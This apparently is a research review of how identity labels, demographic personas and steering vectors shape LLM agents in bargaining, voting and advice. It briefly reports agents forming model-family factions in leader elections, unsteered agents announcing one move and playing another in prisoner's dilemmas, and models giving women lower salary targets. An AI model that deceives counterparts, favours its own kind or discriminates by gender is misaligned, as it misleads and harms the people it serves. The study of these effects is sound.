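Tokens are the word fragments that models generate, and deployers usually pay for them. Labels raised token use by an average of 55% across the two games and lowered average success from 96% to 81%. The success averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where groups nearly always failed even without labels.

One game with a science question shows how a label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent whose answer was C, because it said Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, it received messages only from two Qwen agents, both of which gave C, and it then changed its own answer. The agent it had voted for won seven of the nine votes, and the group submitted C. The label clearly influenced the first agent's vote, but the arguments in those two messages may have contributed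 as much as the label to its change of answer.

### A convenient way to coordinate?

These agents may have had no loyalty to their families at all. When candidates don't differ in any relevant way, a voter has little basis for choosing between them, and a label at least provides one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. Similar agents can find it difficult to coordinate when nothing stands out. *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows that identical agents who act at the same time without communicating fail both to divide up targets and to agree on a shared one.

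The rules of Exclusion make the labels especially useful. A group wins when the number of remaining agents falls to the size of its smallest family, so removing every family but one is a plan everyone can easily understand. One agent proposed a target because removing it would cut the Gpt faction from three to two and leave the other factions at three. That choice could reflect a count of faction sizes as much as hostility toward the Gpt agents.

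Some messages in Leader Election appealed to a shared group interest. One agent with a false Gpt label wrote that supporting a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence", although the instructions gave the Gpt agents no such interest. The agents were told that the leader would speak to humans for the whole group and relay their orders, which may have made the position seem worth competing for.

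Labels didn't help nine-agent groups agree sooner. Groups with true labels took almost 10 rounds to elect a leader, compared with about 7 for groups without labels. The voting rule may explain the difference. A leader needs seven of the nine votes, and two families of three have only six, so a candidate needs support from all three families. Factions may form because agents can easily coordinate with their own family, but they can still delay agreement across the group.

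Giving agents something to lose could help separate convenience from favouritism. Chen (2026) did this in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Agents with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold divided 10 points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, and in one of the two versions they could also keep points for themselves.

When agents could not keep points for themselves, the label alone made most models strongly favour their own group. In the twelve models with the largest effects, the median effect was about 6 points out of 10. It fell to about 2 when agents could keep points, so an explicit incentive outweighed much of the label's effect. Deleting the prompt's reminder that the agent would "receive nothing either way" cut GPT-4.1-mini's share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter.

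Agents' behaviour depended more on what they had seen their group do. After ten rounds in which groups had favoured their own members, most models did the same even when they lost points by doing so. Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. If everyone in the script had split evenly, agents showed little favouritism. If their own group had favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models did too. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no lasting attachment to the group.

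That could also help explain the factions in Leader Election. Once a few agents appeal to their model families, the agents who receive those messages may copy them. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test this, but between 59% and 62% of messages in their 12-agent elections named a family when the labels were true.

The newest models in Chen's study hardly favoured their own group by default. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra split the points almost exactly evenly, whether or not giving had a cost. But after a scripted history in which each group had favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Opus 5.5 by only 0.8. A system built from Astra agents might therefore remain impartial until other agents began to favour their own groups.

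Chen's results don't show that the newest models would avoid factions in an election, because dividing points doesn't require anyone to agree. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open models of modest size. Their proposed remedy is still easy to apply, because the software that assigns work can record which model is which without showing the agents.

### People who bargain with an "AI"

Labels also affect how people treat those they bargain with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) ran an online experiment in the United States with groups of three. The interface labeled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was a person. Players didn't know their own labels, so those labeled AI had no reason to behave differently at the outset.

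The analysis covers 2,234 people from 776 groups. Each group played ten rounds and had 12 points to divide in each. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. They bargained by moving around a grid of possible divisions, and a deal became final once at least two players had held the same position for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost its value steadily over two minutes. The researchers paid each player a bonus for one round chosen at random.

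In groups with both labels, players who appeared as AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, 18% less than the £0.88 earned by those who appeared as Human. The AI-labelled players were also part of the final deal slightly less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms in the deals that included these players and 29% to exclusion from deals.

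The difference began with the opening offers. When players who appeared as Human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Even when all three players accepted the deal, an earnings gap of about £0.12 a round remained. A company that checked only whether its AI agent was included in agreements would miss most of the disadvantage.

The design does not establish the reason. Players may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought that an AI deserved less. They may also have reacted to how others treated them. Later, 9% of players said they had suspected that the AI opponents were not really AI. Excluding people who dropped out or forgot the labels could also have affected the estimate.

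Godazgar and colleagues described the AI players to some groups as independent agents and to others as possible delegates for a person. They expected people to treat delegates better, because a human would receive the money. Delegates still earned clearly less than players who appeared as Human, by £0.15 a round compared with £0.16 for independent agents. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from mentioning the human principal.

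## Gender, race and other demographic identities

Language models learn from text in which people of different sexes, ages and origins behave differently and are treated differently, and a demographic label such as "You are a woman" could bring those patterns into a negotiation. A purely strategic agent would ignore the label, because it doesn't indicate what to want from a deal, as a job title does, or whom to side with, as a team label does. People don't choose these identities, so anyone who gets worse terms because of one has an obvious complaint.

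### Giving the agent a gender

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, play the ultimatum game as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her). The amount to divide ranged from 2 to 10 units, and each set-up ran 100 times. Average offers stayed between 46% and 48% of the total in every pairing of Josephs and Kellys.

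Responders differed slightly more by gender. The lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time was 1.52 units as a male responder, 1.46 as a female responder, and about 1 with no assigned gender. Giving the responder any identity therefore seems to have mattered much more than which identity it was.

The team also had Qwen-2.5-32B choose between gambles and certain payoffs. The estimates for Joseph and Kelly were almost identical, and both again differed from the baseline. Without a persona, Qwen needed a possible gain about 1.5 times as large as the possible loss before it accepted a gamble, while with either name it gave losses less weight than gains. The estimates for the two names may be unreliable, because three of them are the same round numbers for both (0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), which could mean that the fitting procedure had reached a preset limit.

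Corazzini and colleagues call the gender effects "modest but significant", although they report no significance test for them in the article. Each game also used only one model and one pair of names.

Trust games provide another hint that having a persona matters more than its details. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared their ChatGPT-4 results with an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, who wrote 53 personas with names, genders, addresses and other demographic details. With those personas, GPT-4 sent a median of 70% of its money. Ou and colleagues found a similar level of trust when they told the model to be unselfish, and much less when they gave it no persona. The two studies used different prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

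Kitadai and colleagues also included age and gender in their survey-based personas, but they combined them with 21 measures of economic behaviour, so their results don't show the effect of age or gender alone.

Demographic personas have even less effect on how accurately a model answers knowledge questions. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told four models that they were, for example, female, Hispanic or a migrant, and gave them multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only five showed a significant difference in accuracy, and two of those remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

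### Knowing who is on the other side

An agent may also learn its counterpart's gender or race. Khaki and Choi tested this in a buyer–seller game between GPT-4 Turbo agents playing men and women from four racial groups. A buyer or seller that knew the other side's gender and race made more profit than in negotiations where neither side knew. When two sides negotiate only over price, the informed side's extra profit comes from the other side's share, unless the information also leads to more deals.

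People seem to use such information less. Bejarano, Busso and Santos (2025), in *Strategic Interactions and Gender Cues*, ran trust and ultimatum games with 7,229 people in six Latin American countries. They told some participants in writing whether the other player was a man or a woman, and told others nothing. On average, the information did not change the amount people sent, the share they returned, the offers they made or their willingness to accept an offer. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.2 tokens out of 10 in the amount sent or offered.

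Some pairs showed small effects. Men offered women about 0.18 tokens more than they offered a player of unknown gender. Women were 3.7 percentage points less likely to accept an offer from a woman than the same offer from a player of unknown gender, and 2.8 points less likely to accept one from a man. But with 16 such estimates, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The paper also overstates its results in places. It describes a large and highly significant tendency for women to return more money to men, but the effect in its table is small and less than its standard error.

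Bejarano and colleagues point out that written labels are a weak cue. Gender may matter more when people can see or hear each other, or when the partner is a machine. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, found that people exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled humans. Giving an agent a woman's name could therefore change how customers bargain with it, even if the name has no effect on the agent.

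### Advice that depends on who asks

The effects are much larger when the identity belongs to a person who asks a model for advice. Equally qualified job candidates who ask what salary to request should get the same answer. If the answer changes when only the candidate's identity changes, that is **unequal treatment**. Researchers test for it with an **audit**, in which they send the same request many times and vary only the identity.

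An early audit, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), tested four versions of ChatGPT with 98,800 prompts each. The prompts varied the new employee's gender, university and degree subject, and were written in the voice of either the employee or the employer.

Sorokovikova and colleagues extended this approach to other companies' models and other identities. In their prompts, a user applying for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver asked for a single dollar figure to use as an opening request. Some prompts added a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a refugee". The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus each question 30 times.

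They then compared pairs of identities within the categories of sex, ethnicity and migrant status. The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), whereas chance would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. The share ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Mini to 34% for Mixtral. Recommended salaries were often substantially lower for women than for men. They were mostly lower for refugees than for other migrants, and tended to be higher for expatriates.

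Combining identities widened the differences. A "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher recommendations than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. These two personas combine the identities with the highest and lowest average recommendations, so this is close to a worst case. The count measures how often the advice differed, but not by how much. The question always had the same wording, so the 30 repetitions didn't test whether another phrasing would have given the same gaps.

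The most detailed evidence comes from an October 2026 audit, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. Born, Curhan and Bowles first sent 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on questions that professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. The user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three occupations. Men got higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408.

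In the second study, the researchers implied the candidate's gender through first names and pronouns instead of stating it as before. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four recommended higher salaries for candidates with men's names. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and averaged $5,820 across the four. Born and colleagues put little weight on that average because the models differ so much.

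### What a lower target could cost

Claude's $15,915 is a direct measure of unequal treatment, because the two groups of candidates had the same qualifications, experience and jobs. The cost to a woman who follows the advice depends on how much of the gap survives the negotiation. It also depends on how long it lasts, since employers often calculate raises as a percentage of current pay. If g is the gap in the recommendation, f the fraction that reaches the final salary, r the annual raise and n the number of years, the total loss is:

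loss = g × f × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

If half the gap reached the final salary and raises were 3% a year, a woman would lose about $91,000 over ten years with Claude's advice and about $9,100 with Llama's. Her choice of model would then matter more than most of what she could do to prepare.

Nobody has measured f. Born and colleagues studied the advice the models gave and did not track what users did with it. Some candidates will ignore the advice, and some employers have fixed pay scales. A lower request might also make an offer slightly more likely, which would offset part of the loss.

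The advice to women and men also differed on topics other than salary. In the open-ended study, 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options and 89% of the mentions of client engagement. None of the users had said anything about their families or preferences.

In the second study, the models ranked 25 job terms by importance for the candidate. The odds that remote or hybrid work would rank higher were 2.32 times as great for women as for men, while the odds for stock options were 0.61 times as great. If each term had a 50% chance of making the top half of a man's list, remote work would have a 70% chance of making the top half of a woman's, and stock options would have a 38% chance.

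These priorities could cost a candidate more than the salary figure does, and the cost is harder to notice. A woman can compare a recommended salary with published pay data, but she is unlikely to know that a man with her résumé would have been told about equity first. Each piece of advice she gets may be sensible. The employer, by contrast, usually has the records to compare what men and women receive.

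Models sometimes favour women. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to mark a user's answer to a test question. Wherever the results differed significantly by gender, the models were more likely to accept a woman's answer as correct, even when it was wrong, and such leniency would not help her prepare for a negotiation.

### Traits that enter through the instructions

In all these studies, the prompt gave the model some sign of who the person was. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's traits can affect a deal without any such sign. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

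Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and another for a seller, and could test both in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Participants earned a bonus equal to their agents' average gain across the two roles, divided by 1,000. For example, a participant whose agents gained an average of $2,400 as buyers and $1,800 as sellers would receive $2.10.

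The bonus gave everyone the same goal, because even people who disliked conflict or cared little about money earned more when their agent got a better price. The researchers could therefore treat differences in results as differences in how people instructed their agents, not in what they wanted. A separate group negotiated over the same car themselves.

The AI agents' results depended heavily on who had written their instructions, whereas the results of neutral tools should have varied only because of randomness in the model's output. The participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. The agents' results also varied at least as much as those of people who bargained for themselves.

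eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* provides some further details second-hand. The company sells simulated shoppers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 took part in the human negotiations. Differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the $4,000. Even splits made up about 35% of the deals between people but only 14% of those between agents.

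The effect of gender sometimes reversed when agents negotiated on people's behalf. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when they negotiated themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. This may be because writing firm instructions in private is easier than being firm with another person, though that explanation would need its own test.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term **machine fluency** for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's objective effectively. A fluent user might give the agent an opening price, a walkaway price and a rule for making concessions. A less fluent user might write "get me a good deal" and leave the model to decide what that means.

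eLLMo treats machine fluency as everything that the measured characteristics fail to explain, which is too broad. The unexplained part could also include effort, since some people probably spent longer testing their prompts for a bonus of a few dollars. And Imas and colleagues found that people's characteristics partly predict machine fluency, so it can't consist only of what those characteristics leave out.

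Better models made little difference to these results, according to Imas's slides. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), by contrast, Claude agents traded books on employees' behalf, and when the company re-ran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But Anthropic supplied the instructions for those re-runs, and they may have varied less than playbooks written by hundreds of different people.

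### Equal treatment with unequal outcomes

The car experiment produced **unequal outcomes**, meaning that people with different characteristics got different results on average, whether or not anything treated them differently. If a man and a woman had submitted the same instructions, their agents would have had the same prospects. The inequality arose because different people tended to write different instructions.

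If the measured characteristics explain 16.9% of the variation in results, their correlation with the results is about 0.41 (the square root of 0.169). If one author's predicted result, based on these characteristics, is one standard deviation above the average prediction and another's is one standard deviation below it, their agents' expected gains would differ by 0.82 standard deviations of the actual results. With a standard deviation of $1,000 in actual results, the first author could expect about $820 more from the same car. This gap reflects all the measured characteristics, including personality, so the gap due to gender alone would be smaller.

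Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes call for different remedies, which sometimes conflict. An adviser that gave men and women identical salary targets would treat them equally, but women might still end up with less if employers responded to them differently. Born and colleagues suggest that a system could instead be designed to counteract stereotyped priorities and narrow existing gaps. Doing so by giving women higher targets than equally qualified men would be unequal treatment.

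### Should a simulation reproduce real differences?

Some group differences are real, and a simulation without them would be inaccurate. A government predicting how a pay-transparency law would affect salary negotiations needs simulated workers who respond like actual workers. If women on average care more about flexible hours, removing that preference from the simulation would be a mistake.

This argument depends on how large the real differences are. Bejarano and colleagues report how men and women behaved in several games in which each player had 10 tokens. Their means and standard deviations are enough to calculate how much of the variation between people gender accounts for:

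| Decision | Men | Women | Variation explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent in the trust game | 3.96 | 3.41 | 2.0% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 45% | 41% | 1.0% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 4.00 | 3.68 | 1.2% |
| Amount given in the dictator game | 3.86 | 3.59 | 0.6% |
| Contribution to a public good | 5.19 | 4.94 | 0.3% |

Gender accounts for only 2% of the variation, even for the largest difference. If the amounts sent followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would send more than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. A realistic simulation would therefore contain two groups that overlap almost completely. A simulation in which all the women behaved one way and all the men another would be wrong even if both averages were right.

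A model can also get the direction of a gender difference wrong. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma's female proposers as slightly more concerned for the other player than its male ones, but in the Latin American games men gave slightly more. Other human studies disagree with each other. Ou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which men were slightly more trusting than women and equally trustworthy, along with several experiments in which women were more trustworthy. They also describe a large German study in which trust rose and then fell with age among men but did not vary with age among women. A model given only the word "female" cannot reproduce a pattern like that, and there is no single human result for it to match.

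There is stronger evidence that models exaggerate the effects of personality than that they exaggerate the effects of demographics. In Ferraz and colleagues' study, dark-factor prompts changed models' offers by about a third more than the same trait changed people's. No study covered here compares models with people on the same task for gender or race. The salary gaps in Born and colleagues' second study were between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, while the largest effect on offers in the Latin American experiment was 0.13. However, recommending a salary and dividing tokens are too different for this comparison to prove much.

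Born and colleagues compared the models' priorities with human judgments. They asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 job terms with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women over men (a correlation of −0.71, with preferences scored so that positive values favour men). This shows the models follow a common stereotype. To show that they are realistic, researchers would have to ask men and women what they want from a job and compare the gap between their answers with the gap in the models' answers.

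The advice would not be justified even if it relied on accurate group averages. Born and colleagues argue that applying such an average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination. They also cite research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. Advice that puts flexible hours first and barely mentions equity may therefore help create the preference it is supposed to reflect.

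This objection is much stronger for an adviser than for a simulation. An assistant can ask a candidate whether childcare matters to her instead of guessing from her name. A simulated worker stands in for a population, and nobody can ask it about real preferences.

### Is it enough to remove the identity fields?

The simplest remedy is to leave gender, race and age out of the prompt. This would probably have helped in Khaki and Choi's buyer–seller game, where knowing the other side's identity raised profits. They also found that adding a persona designed to improve the buyer's negotiating strategy could reduce the bias, which would be useful when the identity has to stay in the prompt.

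Names and pronouns can still convey demographic information after a field is deleted. Born and colleagues found gaps in all four models when gender was apparent only from names and pronouns. Names can also suggest race. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* describes an earlier audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, in which names associated with Black women led to the least favourable results. The disparity was present in car sales, though smaller than in some other scenarios. Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names, so their results do not show how race and gender combine.

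Even if a deployer replaces names with numbers and removes pronouns, an assistant with a memory may still have the user's gender stored from a conversation months earlier. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that such assistants can gradually collect all the details that a researcher would otherwise have to put in a prompt. Few people would spell out the compound persona of a Hispanic woman who is a refugee in a single question, but that persona becomes much more plausible when the details can come from a year of chats.

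The language of the conversation is harder to remove than a demographic field, and Gemini agents closed far more deals in Korean than in English. Writing style may be even harder to remove. Imas and colleagues' agents were never given the characteristics of the people who wrote their instructions, so there was no field to delete. A deployer could have another model rewrite every user's instructions in a standard style, but if some users specify a walkaway price and others don't, the rewriting will not supply the missing prices.

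Asking users what they want is likely to work better than removing a demographic word from the prompt. A salary adviser could show everyone the same list of job terms and ask which ones matter to them before recommending anything. A purchasing agent could require its user to set a limit and an opening offer before it starts. This would help less fluent users without requiring the deployer to know who they are. Practice alone is unlikely to be enough, since participants in Imas and colleagues' study could test their prompts as often as they liked and still got very different results.

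Any remedy has to be checked, but a deployer that has removed demographic data lacks some of the information needed to do so. An audit with invented candidates can detect unequal treatment without any data on real users, but detecting unequal outcomes requires knowing which users belong to which group and what deals they got. To find unequal outcomes, a deployer would have to keep demographic data away from the agent but make it available, with users' consent, to the people who examine the agent's results.

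## How personas act inside the model

A persona can affect the split or price a model chooses only by changing the model's internal calculations. Prompt experiments record only the prompt and the model's choice. With open models, researchers can also measure how the persona changes those calculations. They can also make a model more generous or more agreeable by altering the calculations directly, without a persona prompt.

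### Turning a trait into a direction

A language model breaks text into tokens and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A series of layers recalculates these numbers, and the output of the last layer determines how likely each possible next token is. The numbers at each layer are the model's **activations**. People can't read them directly, but they reflect the meaning of the text, so "selfish" and "generous" produce different activations in otherwise identical prompts.

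A **steering vector** is the average difference between a model's activations when its answers show a trait and when they don't. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about subjects such as charity and helping co-workers. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50.

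They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer, then averaged the differences between the paired answers:

x = (1/n) × Σ(Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the activations for the altruistic and self-interested answers in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. To steer the model, they added the vector x to its activations a while it wrote a new answer:

a′ = a + βx

The number β sets how strongly the model is pushed toward the trait. A value of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes it away from the trait. Sun and Zhang applied this push at layer 20 of 28.

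Real vectors are very long, but this example uses only two numbers. Suppose the model's activations average (5, 2) for altruistic answers and (3, 3) for self-interested ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, −1). If the activations in a new game are (4, 2), steering with β = 1.5 adds 1.5 times the vector, which changes them to (7, 0.5).

Researchers can also use the vector to measure altruism without changing the activations. They multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results to get a score. In the example, the altruistic average scores 8 and the self-interested average scores 3.

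### Giving is easier to raise than to lower

Sun and Zhang used this score to look for traces of persona prompts in six games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen's answers scored higher on the altruism direction after altruistic instructions than after self-interested ones. This test was fairly easy to pass because the instructions appear to be the same ones used to produce that direction, and new wordings would have made it harder.

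The researchers then removed the instructions and steered the model instead. In the dictator game, Qwen gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 when steered at β = 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" went from almost never appearing to appearing about once per answer, while "utility" nearly disappeared.

Negative steering had a much smaller effect. Giving fell slightly as β decreased to −2, but stronger negative steering increased Qwen's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Some of that increase may reflect a general breakdown, since at extreme strengths the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or made choices that didn't match its stated reasons.

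Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the model. Alternatively, Qwen may already have been fairly selfish, which left little room for it to become more so. But Zhang and colleagues found that a model that sends little money in the trust game can still be steered to send less. They built a vector from the words "generous" and "selfish" in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness.

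The prompts may explain the difference. One of Sun and Zhang's "self-interested" prompts emphasised "reciprocity and fair exchange", and others allowed helping when it required little sacrifice. The negative end of their vector may therefore represent caution or reciprocity more than selfishness, and pushing a model towards reciprocity might not make it give less.

### Forgiving words and unforgiving moves

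Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly. GPT-4.1-mini rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving with positive steering in all eight scenarios, but in several of them Qwen's choices became less forgiving.

Steering Qwen towards forgiveness made its choices less forgiving in two games. In the trust game, the other player had kept everything the last time. Without steering, Qwen tended to express sympathy for that player's difficulties and focus on what it could gain by investing. With strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" but sent less, around $30. Steering also made Qwen less forgiving in a game where it could pay $5 to make the other player lose $15, after that player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool.

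The punishment game is the clearer case because paying to hurt someone is hard to describe as forgiving, whereas a small investment could be a sensible way to offer a second chance.

The method may have caused the mismatch between Qwen's words and its choices. The forgiveness vector came from every word of Qwen's answers to general questions, and most of those words were explanation, so it may have captured how a forgiving adviser talks more than how a forgiving player acts. The altruism vector had a milder version of the same problem. In a game about compensating someone for a $100 loss, altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the amount offered rose by only half.

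The ratings also depend heavily on one judge. GPT-4.1-mini chose which answers went into the vectors and then rated the steered answers, so any quirk in how it judges forgiveness would affect both steps. It also extracted the choices from the text, but reading a dollar amount takes much less judgment. Ferraz and colleagues saw a similar split with prompts, where responders' reasons followed their assigned personality more closely than their decisions did. Anyone who audits a negotiating agent by reading its messages could make the same mistake as the judge.

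### Expectations of other players

Sun and Zhang wanted to separate how an agent acts from how it expects others to act. They built vectors from instructions to assume that other people were generous or selfish, or forgiving or unforgiving. They also reversed the games, so that Qwen predicted how the other player would treat it.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for Qwen's own conduct did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The model therefore seems to represent "I am altruistic" and "others are altruistic" partly separately.

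Sun and Zhang compared the two kinds of vector only on predictions. Their results don't show how higher expectations would affect Qwen's own moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that expects cooperation might return it or take advantage of it.

### Agreeableness in a repeated game

Steering can change a model's moves as well as its words. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) tested the Big Five traits in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They used **representation engineering**, a general name for reading and altering activations, on Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They compared its activations under prompts that said its personality was "100%" or "0%" a given trait. They then took the main pattern in the differences, rather than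 a simple average, and added it to the middle layers at a strength of 3.5.

Agreeableness had the largest effects on forgiveness, retaliation and exploitability. The table shows median rates.

| Behaviour | No steering | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when an opponent returns to cooperation | 0% | 75% |
| Defects in response to a defection | 100% | 25% |
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0% | 44% |
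| Announces one move and plays another | 70% | 0–10% |

The third row shows the downside of the changes in the first two. Scores in this game are years in prison. Two defectors serve three years each, while a cooperator who meets a defector serves five and the defector goes free. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, an unsteered agent would serve 30 years. An agent that cooperated 44% of the time would serve 38.8 years, and its opponent's sentence would fall from 30 years to 16.8.

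When both players were steered to be agreeable, they served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered players. This could greatly benefit a deployer that controls both sides, such as a company whose own agents have to share resources. A deployer that sends an agreeable agent to bargain with strangers risks a worse outcome if they defect.

These increases are large, whereas prompts for extra agreeableness had little effect on Keluskar and colleagues' coding teams. Without steering, Mistral-Nemo had a lot of room to improve. Ong and colleagues also chose a steering strength of 3.5 to maximise the effect, so weaker steering might change behaviour much less.

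### Do persona prompts use the same route?

A steering experiment shows that changing a model's activations can alter its choice, but not that a persona prompt changes them in the same way. Adding a large vector may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that breaks activations into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as an equal split. They found 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts.

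They then used **activation patching**, giving Llama the generous prompt but replacing the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Because these values came from the model's normal response to the selfish persona, the test was closer to what a prompt does.

Replacing 328 features that were more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 327 features that were more active in simple judgments and 0.6 for a similar number of randomly chosen features. The reasoning-related features therefore account for more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two personas. Replacing features associated with emotional words had little effect, which suggests that "selfish" did not work mainly by giving the model a hostile tone.

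The results also bear on whether a persona gives the model a motive or tells it which moves to make. Zhang and colleagues' vector came from the dictator game but also changed behaviour in the trust, ultimatum and public goods games, so it must represent more than a rule for one game. But some of its features promote words such as "zero" and "equal", which could be answers in any of these games. Positive steering raised the lowest offer that Llama would accept in the ultimatum game. A purely generous responder would accept lower offers, so the vector seems closer to fairness than to generosity.

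The researchers tested whether the vector pushed all numbers up or down by applying it to three arithmetic puzzles, and found almost no change. This is some evidence that it does not, but a puzzle with one correct answer is probably harder to influence than a choice about how much to give.

Other evidence suggests that prompts and steering can work differently. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. When they steered a feature related to risk or altruism, it became the most active feature in the model. A persona prompt barely changed the ranking of the most active features, but it changed choices in a gambling task more than steering did.

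Demographic personas may have their own directions in the model's internal representations. *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) extracted vectors for changes such as "male" to "female" in a dictator game and altered them to change how those characteristics affected the model's decisions.

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, so the evidence comes from open models, and most studies used just one. This evidence can't establish that GPT-5.2 or Claude represents a selfish persona in the same way. Even in Llama, Zhang and colleagues did not work out how the features interact, so they identified only part of the process by which a word leads to a choice.

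### Biographies, disguises and vectors

Fan and colleagues found that steering allowed finer control than a short persona. Their agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a larger prize. Without a persona, they switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Calling them "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. Steering at two moderate strengths lowered the switching point to about 75 and 65–70 tokens. Prompts could also produce gradual changes in some tasks, such as the ultimatum game, where varying the mix of worked examples in the prompt moved the lowest acceptable offer from roughly 10 to 40 tokens.

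In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts from 60 fictional American biographies, including that of Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm". They collected about 25,000 dictator-game offers from each of seven open models. Differences between the personas explained about 65% of the variation in offers from Gemma 3, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models.

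Disguising the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount, had a stronger effect. Models generally moved towards offering nothing, and two Llama 4 models offered nothing at all. Asking a model for advice could have a similar effect. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it played Player A, but only 1% when it advised Player A.

Cook and colleagues also built steering vectors, which they call control vectors, from prompts that described "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". They built the vectors using the currency version of the dictator game, but the vectors also moved offers in the ordinary version towards zero or an even split, depending on the steering direction. Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, moved towards an even split only at extreme steering strengths.

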